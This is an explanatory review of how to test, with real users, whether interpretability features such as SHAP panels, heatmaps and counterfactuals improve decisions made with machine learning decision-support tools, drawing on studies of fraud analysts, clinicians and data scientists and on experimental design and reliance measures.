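# Testing whether interpretability features help users of machine learning decision-support tools before deployment

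## What are interpretability features, and why test them with users?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Many of these tools include interface elements meant to show how the model works or why it gave a particular output. These elements are called interpretability features. Designers hope these features will help users follow good advice and catch bad advice, and a user test is the way to find out whether they do.

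*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one such tool, which fraud analysts use to review card payments for a large online retailer. A machine learning model gives every transaction a risk score between 0 and 1000. The retailer's system automatically approves transactions that score under 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. An analyst reviews each of the rest and approves it, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague. The analyst sees the score along with the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history. For their experiment, the researchers added a panel listing the six inputs that moved the score most, with red for inputs that pushed it towards fraud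 and green for inputs that pushed it away.

The red and green panel is the interpretability feature. It is an example of feature attribution, the most familiar kind, but the same screen could show several other kinds. The examples below are invented, except for the attribution panel.

| Kind of feature | What a user would see |
|---|---|
| Displayed internals | The model's own workings, such as the weight that a linear model gives each input |
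| Feature attribution | A score for each input, showing how far it pushed this one prediction up or down |
| Heatmap | Colour laid over the parts of an image or text that counted most, for instance one edge of a photographed mole |
| Similar examples | Past transactions that resemble this one, with their outcomes |
| Counterfactual | A change that would flip the output: "with matching addresses, the model would have approved this purchase" |
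| Confidence score | How sure the model is of its prediction, say 70% |
| Written rationale | A sentence or paragraph of reasons, often from a language model |

Confidence scores are a borderline case because they show how sure the model is but not why. Real tools also mix different kinds of interpretability features. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) presents two dashboards for a fraud team. One ranks the inputs by their contribution to the prediction. The other displays simple decision rules that hold for cases similar to the current one, and clicking any condition in a rule opens a chart of the corresponding input.

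In the narrow sense, an explanation is information about why the model gave a particular prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more broadly, as any presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. It distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Displayed internals are usually global because the same weights apply to every transaction.

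### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Some models are simple enough to read. For example, a fraud model might start at 300 points, add 0.2 points for every dollar of the purchase, add 150 if the billing and shipping addresses differ, and add 40 for each other purchase on the card in the past hour. A $500 order with mismatched addresses and one recent purchase scores 300 + 100 + 150 + 40 = 590. An analyst can check that by hand, and no separate explanation method is needed because the model is its own explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call these glass-box models in *Position*, and their definition requires that the models stay at a scale people can follow.

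The retailer's actual model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and no analyst could trace a score through it in the minute or so that a review takes. Here a second method has to work out an explanation after the fact. Two of the common ones are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the transaction, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results; the weights of that small model become the explanation. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It considers adding the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one shifts the prediction, so that the contributions sum to the gap between this prediction and the model's average one. (In practice both methods take shortcuts, since the full calculation is usually far too long.)

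Unlike a readable model's own arithmetic, an explanation of this second sort can be wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues collect several warnings about this, including a study in which heatmaps for an image classifier looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that only traces outlines. A person who found such a heatmap sensible would have learned little about the classifier. When an explanation looks odd, the user cannot tell by looking whether the model relied on something silly or the explanation method misreported what the model relied on.

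Readable models also need testing. A linear model with four hundred weights can be inspected, but most people can't take in that many weights. Nauta and colleagues note that some researchers skip evaluation because they consider their model interpretable by design, an assumption that a user test would check.

### What a feature is supposed to improve

An analyst can rely on a tool like this too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, such as approving a low-scoring transaction that was made with a stolen card. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's advice when it is right. A feature that only makes people agree with the model more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a rise in agreement alone is not evidence that the feature works.

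The most ambitious goal is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Suppose an analyst working alone decides 80 of 100 transactions correctly and the model alone gets 85. If the analyst reaches 84 with the model's help, the tool has improved the analyst's work, but the retailer would have done slightly better by letting the model decide everything. At 88, the pair would do better than either alone. To beat the model, the analyst must correct more of its errors than he or she introduces by overriding its correct predictions. An explanation should help by showing which predictions to doubt.

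### From expert systems to explainable AI

Researchers have hoped for this since long before modern machine learning. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning it reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that showing the rule in English might partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

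*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how these worked in a session where MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays the current goal (to determine the organism's category), the facts already established about the organism, and the rule that connects them: if the infection came from outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up to the next goal. HOW goes the other way and shows where an established fact came from, which in one case was the physician's earlier answer.

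When the MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for a consultation system. But a survey of that kind can't show whether explanations would change what physicians prescribe. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports that many early systems failed to bring the benefits their builders had hoped for, partly because of their explanations. For example, one MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. Printing the rule doesn't tell the physician why living there matters. Critics in the 1980s used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its conclusion. Later systems tried to do better by modelling what the user already knew and wanted to find out.

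MYCIN's failure had causes other than bad explanations. A consultation took about twenty minutes, hospitals had no terminals on the wards, and someone had to enter all the patient's data by hand. These problems would have limited its use however good its explanations were.

Interest then faded along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". The spread of deep neural networks, whose workings were obscure to their users and often to their developers, revived interest. The field that grew up in response is called explainable AI, or XAI. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve computer science conferences and found five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016, with an especially large increase in 2018.

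### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers developed the new methods before they had agreed on how to evaluate them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation largely relied on the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought explanations may be unnecessary where errors have no serious consequences, or where long use has already shown that a system can be trusted. For other systems, they proposed three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use.

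The cheapest level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as the length of an explanation or how far the prediction moves when the inputs that the explanation ranks highest are deleted. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, guess what the model will predict from the input and the explanation (called simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients or fraud analysts decide on transactions.

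Each level takes more resources than the one before, but Doshi-Velez and Kim advised that the lowest level, testing without people, is most appropriate once tests with people have shown that the type of model or explanation is understandable. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) supports this advice with an experiment that varied how correctly feature-attribution-style explanations reflected a simulated AI whose rule the researchers knew. Participants tried to predict the AI's decisions, and less correct explanations reduced the number who could do so accurately. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well above chance, and some differences in correctness did not affect understanding. A method can therefore score perfectly on faithfulness to the model without helping many of its users understand the model.

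### How rarely anyone runs the test

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. The researchers worked with a professional librarian to find the papers in Scopus, a large database of research literature. They then read the 253 papers containing terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation. Of those, 16 were off topic and 109 contained no human evaluation, which left the 128.

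That figure is probably much too low. The calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human study, although nobody on the team read them. The filter searched only titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". It would have excluded an abstract that mentioned "a user study with thirty radiologists" and used none of the listed phrases. It would also have excluded the abstract of Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose experiment had professional fraud analysts deciding on real transactions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this problem in its screening rules, which kept papers that never explicitly mentioned a user study if their results suggested one.

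Suh and colleagues concede that their search may be imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers with human studies only to 7%. Other counts suggest that the error could be larger. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from leading conferences, published from 2014 to 2020, that introduced an explanation method, and 22% of them included a user study. For that rate to hold across Suh's collection, it would have to contain about 4,000 human studies, some 31 times as many as the team found. However, Suh's Scopus search was broader and included any paper with the right keywords, even work that uses explanations for scientific discovery and has no end users to test.

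Narrower counts are closer to Nauta's. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactuals and found that researchers had tested 21% of them with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to check 617 more recent papers from three machine learning conferences, and it classified 11% as reporting a user study. Their count leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common. The researchers reviewed 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A fair estimate seems to be that between one in ten and one in five papers at prominent machine learning venues include a user study.

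Tests with the people who would actually use a tool are even rarer. In Nauta's review, 23% of the papers with user studies recruited domain experts, or roughly 16 of all 312 papers (one in twenty). Even a weak study can count as a user study. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) had five audit and compliance professionals rate the explanations for 20 flagged transactions on a five-point scale. They said the explanations gave them language for drafting audit findings, which may well be useful. But the ratings do not measure whether the professionals would have caught a transaction that the model had flagged by mistake.

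Practice outside published papers seems no better. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Four said they had run a user study, and fifteen said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

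## What do designers assume explanations will do for users?

Amarasinghe and colleagues begin their fraud paper by listing five uses that explanations are supposed to have. Developers could find faults before release, such as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. Managers could decide whether to adopt a model. Front-line staff could decide whether to follow a particular prediction, and could also choose among possible responses to it. People affected by a decision could contest it or learn what they would need to change to get a different outcome.

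Of the five uses, the two for front-line staff matter most to a decision-support tool. A designer of a tool that predicts late deliveries described the second in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), saying that nothing will help if a storm is holding up the goods, but a smaller problem may need only a quick phone call. The five uses also call for different designs. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), developers often prefer detailed numbers, clinicians and analysts need something they can read quickly, and people affected by a decision need plain language about what it means for them.

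One of Amarasinghe's examples shows how many steps must succeed for an explanation to help. A model built to find pneumonia patients at high risk of dying gave patients with asthma unreasonably low scores, because hospitals routinely treated them more intensively and the model had no information about the treatment. A doctor might see such a score beside a panel showing that asthma lowered it. The panel helps only if the doctor looks at it, understands that asthma lowered the score, realizes that this makes no medical sense, and therefore distrusts the score. But the doctor might instead notice that the other inputs look sensible and trust the score more.

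Designers who add an explanation to a tool are usually assuming some or all of the following, each of which a test could refute:

1. Users read the explanation.
2. They understand it, so that they can say what it shows or predict what the model will do with a new case.
3. They follow correct predictions more often. The measure is agreement with correct predictions, the share of cases where the model is right and the user follows it.
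4. They catch more wrong predictions. The measure is error recovery, the share of cases where the model is wrong and the user still reaches the right answer.
5. They decide faster.

These assumptions can conflict. Reading an explanation takes time, and the retailer in Amarasinghe's experiment judges its analysts on speed as well as correctness. Product teams also tend to care more about the third assumption than the fourth. Liao and her co-authors found that teams mostly worry about users trusting the system too little, and want explanations to raise adoption. Such a team would be satisfied with an explanation that made users agree with the system every time.

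In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) say that a successful explanation needs an accurate prediction, an explanation method that is faithful to the model and meets the user's needs, and a user who understands and uses the result. By that definition, any explanation of a wrong prediction fails. That seems too strict for decision support, where users most need help when the prediction is wrong.

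### Do researchers design explanations for themselves?

These assumptions may arise because researchers build explanations for people like themselves, as Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) suggested in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. The subtitle borrows from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that programmers left in charge of design produce software that suits programmers. Miller and his colleagues expected the same result if the experts who understand a model best decide what counts as a good explanation of it.

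Some have argued that researchers could design better explanations by learning how people explain things to each other. For example, a "why" question usually contains a hidden comparison. Someone who asks why Mr. Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. "Because he was hot" doesn't answer that, since heat would explain either choice. A fraud analyst who asks why an order scored so high may mean "higher than the similar one I just approved", and a list of the inputs that mattered for this order wouldn't explain the difference. People also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they tend to prefer simple explanations even when more complex ones are more probable.

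As evidence, Miller and his co-authors checked 22 papers from the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Of the 17 that were about explainable AI, 11 cited no social science research on explanation, and only one had derived its method from such research. Four had used data from studies of human behaviour in their evaluation. (Suh and colleagues, retelling this scan, wrote that none had done any empirical testing, which doesn't match the original tally.)

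This evidence is thin, as Miller and colleagues admit when they call the scan "merely illustrative". They also single out for praise the creators of LIME, who cited none of the social science but ran a series of experiments with people. Designers can therefore overlook that literature and still pay attention to users.

### What developers produce for nurses and patients

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students to explain a model to a nurse, across two semesters of a course on software engineering and machine learning. This shows how developers respond to such a request, which a scan of papers can't. Of the students, 63% had data science experience from jobs, internships or research, and 51% had worked or interned as software engineers.

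The students had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The device would grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each student received a trained model and a set of eye images, and had about eight hours to produce two web documents. One explained the device in general, like a handbook, and the other explained a single patient's result.

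The researchers tested whether a written policy would improve the explanations. In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of the policy. Some saw a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for accessible, plain-language documentation; the others saw the same sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, and some versions gave no purpose. Students chose the audience for their explanations and judged for themselves whether they had complied with the policy. Neither the policy's length nor its stated purpose made much difference.

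In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed requirements, and their grades depended on meeting them. The researchers also told the students to write the handbook for nurses and volunteers and the other document for patients.

Most students used tools they already knew. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of single results included an eye image with highlighted pixels or boxes, often with no advice on how to read it. Over half of the handbooks gave technical statistics such as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement. The researchers looked only at handbooks meant for nurses and results meant for patients, and identified four common failures. One document could have several.

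| Failure | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable even for experts, or technically wrong | 7% of patient documents, 12% of handbooks | A printout of SHAP scores for the top row of pixels |
| Requires machine learning expertise | 88% of all documents | "Confusion matrix" with no translation into medical or everyday terms |
| Requires medical expertise | 22% of patient documents | "Neovascularization", unexplained |
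| Ignores how people will use the device | 66% of all documents | Accuracy for each patient group, with no warning to take care with the weaker ones |

Grading improved compliance with nearly every requirement, but not always by enough. Even in the second experiment, only 20% of students properly disclosed the personal data behind a result, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The share of patient documents that required machine learning expertise fell only from 88% to 86%. The only significant improvement was in the fourth failure, especially in the handbooks. That failure appeared in 24% of the graded handbooks and 79% of the graded patient documents. The policy made students write about limitations and harms, which probably forced them to think about how people would use the device. It also required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained readers, but only four patient documents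 across both experiments reached it.

No nurse or patient read the students' work. The researchers judged its quality themselves, after interviewing clinicians, regulators and people with diabetes, and they acknowledge that they may have been harsher than ordinary users would be. Few patients can probably interpret a SHAP score, but the experiments did not test whether patients would have been misled, skipped the page, or found what they needed anyway. The students also chose their tools partly because their course had taught them LIME and similar methods, and a commercial team would normally have better access to clinicians. The results therefore apply best to developers working without specialist help, which Nahar and colleagues believe is the usual situation.

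One of the few students who did well told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and that they should see a specialist urgently. The clinicians whom the researchers had consulted wanted less detail than even the best documents gave. By the norms of clinical communication, a patient needs the result, the next step and someone to contact with questions, and almost none of that is about the model.

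Help with writing might fix some of the wording in explanations. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) reports a small test in which six developers wrote explanations of software with and without a tool based on writing guidelines. Users preferred the version written with the tool in 9 of 12 pairs, but preferring an explanation doesn't mean they understood it.

### Can data scientists use their own tools?

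Two studies led by Harmanpreet Kaur suggest that even many data scientists can't use explanations, though they should be able to if researchers build explanations for people like themselves.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. The researchers then built those problems into an exercise in which a model uses 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average, and here it made the predictions spike at 38.

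Eleven data scientists then explored the data and model, five with SHAP and six with plots of a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that fits one curve for each input and adds up the results. Only four questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that three of the job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants caught two or three of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right.

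The third stage was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. When asked what the scores on the plots represented, 5.6% of participants answered accurately for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of plot. Around half did not understand the plots at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

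Participants who saw the scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the plots did affect their judgment, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Across all groups, roughly two thirds rated the model as more ready than not, and many did so on intuition or after a quick look at the plots. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings.

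The survey had no group without a tool, so it can't show that the plots made data scientists so eager to deploy the model. Perhaps they would have approved it anyway, especially since approval in a survey has no consequences.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison with an ordinary coding notebook. In this preregistered experiment, 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about similar income data and a model trained on it. One group had the notebook, two had ready-made plots from either a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards made by either Microsoft or Google.

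| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 minutes | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 3.9 minutes | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google dashboard | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The groups with interpretability tools scored only slightly higher. They probably weren't guessing, since the researchers had written some of the wrong options to be tempting. In one question, participants had to work out the model's prediction from a plot of each input's contribution. The contributions added up to a high income, but the plot also had a large negative bar for the model's starting value, and one wrong option was based on that bar alone.

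The researchers attribute the results to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for how people reason with limited time, information and attention. People settle for an option that seems good enough instead of weighing every one, and a clear plot offers a good-enough answer almost immediately. The researchers had hoped interactive features would encourage more careful thought, but participants found the dashboards tiring and were no more accurate with them.

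Experienced participants also settled for such answers, although they were slightly less likely to pick the one that merely looked right on the plot. In exploratory analyses, participants who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate, and those who found their setup easier to use put in less effort. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings could easily choose the wrong version of a tool.

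However, the notebook group also had access to some explanations. Their notebook included code for ranking the inputs, and one of the five optional hints contained the same kind of plot that the other groups saw. They opened three hints on average. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with explanations that people have to look for or build. The notebook group spent some of those twenty minutes reading documentation and writing code, and that work may have helped them, rather than the absence of plots. These participants were also examining a model, not using its advice to decide a case. Still, the first two assumptions, about reading and understanding, should have been easiest to meet with this audience. Of the five assumptions, only the one about speed held, and the faster work produced worse answers.

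### Starting from users' questions

Machine learning researchers and user-experience designers both design explanations. User-experience designers are trained to start with what users want to know, and the 2020 study by Liao and colleagues is a good example of that approach. (Its third author is Sarah Miller, not the Tim Miller of the "inmates" paper.) The researchers asked what question each available explanation method could answer. They then added three categories of descriptive information about a model, to make a question bank with nine categories. The examples here are invented and involve the fraud analyst from earlier.

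| Category | What the analyst might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | What past transactions did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a score of 590 mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and in what way? |
| How | What does the model look at overall? |
| Why | Why did this order score 590? |
| Why not | Why didn't it score as low as the last one? |
| What if | What would the score be if the addresses matched? |
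| How to be that | What would have to change for the model to approve this order? |
| How to still be this | How much could change without affecting the outcome? |

Liao and her co-authors took the question bank to 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, most working on different products, and asked what their users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. Some of the rest were too specific to one product. Others showed gaps in the bank's coverage of topics such as how the system would change over time and what other people had experienced with it.

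"Why" and "why not" questions often ranked at the top, and usually came up after a surprising output. Existing methods handled "why not" badly, as the "inmates" paper would predict. In one participant's tool for forecasting clothing sales, LIME could attribute a poor forecast to a pair of jeans being boot cut, but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better. To the researchers' surprise, performance figures repeatedly ranked at the bottom. Several participants also dismissed confidence scores, because users couldn't tell what to do with a number like 67%.

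Some of these designers already doubted the assumptions listed earlier. One couldn't imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about how an AI works. Another said that doctors dislike explanations amounting to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". That designer's team had built a tool that copied how doctors look for evidence, by finding published papers that matched the patient and displaying the relevant statements. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later developed the approach into a full design process in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. In this process, users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They tried it on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

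Matching explanations to users' questions is a fair response to the criticism that designers build only for themselves, but it doesn't confirm their assumptions about what explanations will do. The questions in the 2020 study came from designers at one company rather than from users. Even a perfect list of questions would show what users want to know, not whether the answers improve their decisions. Matching an explanation to a question may not ensure that people understand it, either. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people drew conclusions that went beyond what the explanations covered. Giving them the explanation that did fit their question did not reliably correct how they had read the first one.

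## How can an experiment show whether an explanation helps?

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to give users cases with known answers and record what they decide. The basic experiment compares users who see the explanation with users who see the same cases and predictions without it. Most of the work is ruling out other reasons why one group might do better.

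### The decision and its costs

A test starts with the decision the tool supports and the cost of each mistake. If the online retailer's analysts approve a fraudulent order, the retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor, and a high fraud rate can bring penalties. If they block a genuine order, the retailer may lose the sale and perhaps the customer, though some buyers will pay another way. Amarasinghe and colleagues combined these costs in a measure called percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

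When analysts saw the model's score without an explanation, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%, but regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer genuine orders, and those mistakes cost less than approving fraudulent ones.

Participants also need to know how their choices will be scored. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless the participant had enough information to work out the best one, including the scoring rule and how likely the outcomes are. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain was forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day turns out dry. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but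 only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

Payment is a simple way to show participants how much mistakes matter. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) paid participants 12 cents for every hotel review they correctly judged to be genuine or fake, so every mistake cost them the same amount. But the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the model was, so they had to guess how much to trust its advice.

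### Same cases, same predictions

If one group receives better advice than another, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in their experiments on estimating apartment prices by changing only how they presented the model. Even when they compared a model that used two inputs with one that used eight, they built the two so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly every apartment.

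Matching only the accuracy of the advice is a weaker safeguard. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave groups of people different kinds of help with visual puzzles. They chose the puzzles so that every group shown a model's predictions saw correct ones on six out of ten. But the predictions shown with written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and those shown with heatmaps came from DCNet. If one model's mistakes are easier to spot, the difference could look like an effect of the explanation.

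Researchers should also assign people to displays at random, and randomize the order if one person uses several. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, who each used every display. They saw SHAP explanations first and random placebo explanations last. The analysts were slower with SHAP than with the placebo, but the researchers suspect this was because the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the end.

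### Which groups to compare

A full experiment has four groups, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Group | What users see besides the case | What comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing | |
| Prediction-only | The prediction | Whether the prediction helps |
| Placebo | The prediction and a random or irrelevant explanation | Whether the mere presence of an explanation changes decisions |
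| Explanation | The prediction and the real explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

A trial without a group that sees only the prediction can't show that the explanation helped, because the users who saw an explanation also saw a prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a study by Lundberg and colleagues of a system that used SHAP explanations to help anaesthesiologists make decisions during surgery. The study had good evidence that the system helped, but no group saw the model's scores without explanations, so the scores may account for the whole benefit.

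In Cohen's puzzle experiment, people without a model solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with a model, including one that saw only the prediction, solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Without the prediction-only group, explanations would have seemed to more than double people's accuracy.

The placebo group is needed because an explanation might change decisions by making the model look competent, whatever the explanation contains. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier, compared with no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the prediction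 alone, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The model was much better than people at this task, so the random highlights probably helped by making people follow it more often. Following it more often would have done harm if the model had been worse than its users.

A placebo also has to be believable. Amarasinghe and colleagues used one placebo made of random inputs and another of plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Analysts rated the information on the screen much worse with either placebo, although the transaction data and the score were still there. If users realize that an explanation is a placebo, they may ignore it or distrust everything else on the screen, and researchers then can't use it to measure the effect of merely having an explanation present.

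Researchers need a no-model group to tell whether the tool makes people worse at some cases than they would have been alone, and whether person and model together do better than either would alone (complementary performance). This group is easy to leave out when the question is about explanations.

### Wrong predictions, hypotheses and sample size

If the model is right in every test case, agreeing with it is always correct, so the most persuasive explanation will look the most helpful. The test therefore needs cases where the model is wrong, but an accurate model produces few of them. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time, so it would have made about two mistakes in a random set of 16 reviews, the number each participant saw. They instead selected reviews so that half of the model's predictions were wrong.

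Showing participants more model errors than they would see in real use gives researchers far more data on how people handle errors. But participants may become suspicious of a model that keeps failing, and their overall accuracy in the test won't match their accuracy with the real tool. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the two unusual apartments in their study at the end, so that a glaring mistake couldn't affect how people treated the earlier cases.

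Researchers should also write down their hypotheses, main measures and sample size before they collect data, because with several groups and half a dozen measures, some difference will probably look impressive by chance. A hypothesis doesn't have to predict a direction. Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered a hypothesis that the displays would affect how well people corrected the model's mistakes, but they didn't predict which display would do better. They reasoned that people who understand a model might be better at catching its errors, or might trust it more and accept them.

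They used a small pilot to calculate how many people they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, and recruited 1,250. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per group in their puzzle experiment, and each person saw only four wrong predictions. The share of wrong predictions that people corrected ranged from 16.2% with written explanations to 37.5% with the model's probabilities for each answer, but this spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). With groups that small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the displays are equally good.

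### Measures for numerical estimates

When users estimate a number, such as a price, researchers can measure how far apart the various estimates are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the following measures, where m is the model's prediction:

- Simulation error is |m − u_m|, where u_m is the user's guess at what the model will predict. A small error suggests that the user understands how the model behaves.
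- Deviation is |m − u_a|, where u_a is the user's own estimate of the true price after seeing the prediction. A small deviation means the user stayed close to the model, which is good only if the model was close to the truth.
- Prediction error is |a − u_a|, where a is the actual price.
- Weight of advice is |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|, where u1 is the user's estimate before seeing the prediction and u2 is the estimate afterwards. It is 0 if the user doesn't move, 0.5 if the user goes halfway to the model's prediction, and 1 if the user adopts it.

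Suppose the model predicts $1 million and two users both end up at $1.1 million, a deviation of $100,000 each. One started at $1.4 million and the other at $1.1 million, so their weights of advice are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0. The model influenced only the first user, which deviation alone can't show.

Weight of advice is undefined when the user's first estimate equals the model's prediction, and unstable when the two are close. The formula also ignores direction, so a user who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who moves the same distance towards it.

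### Measures for choices

Many tools help users choose between options, such as approving or declining an order. For these tools, the two basic measures are agreement with correct predictions (how often users follow the model when it is right) and error recovery (how often users reach the right answer when the model is wrong).

With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong prediction is left with the right answer. With more than two, a user can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, which doesn't count as recovery.

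Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. An analyst who approves a genuine order after the model recommends approval may have relied on the model or needed no help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants for an answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases where, of the first answer and the advice, one is correct and the other is wrong.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Schemmer's name for it |
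|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They then calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance).
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

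Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual, because someone who would have made the same mistake alone doesn't count as over-relying.

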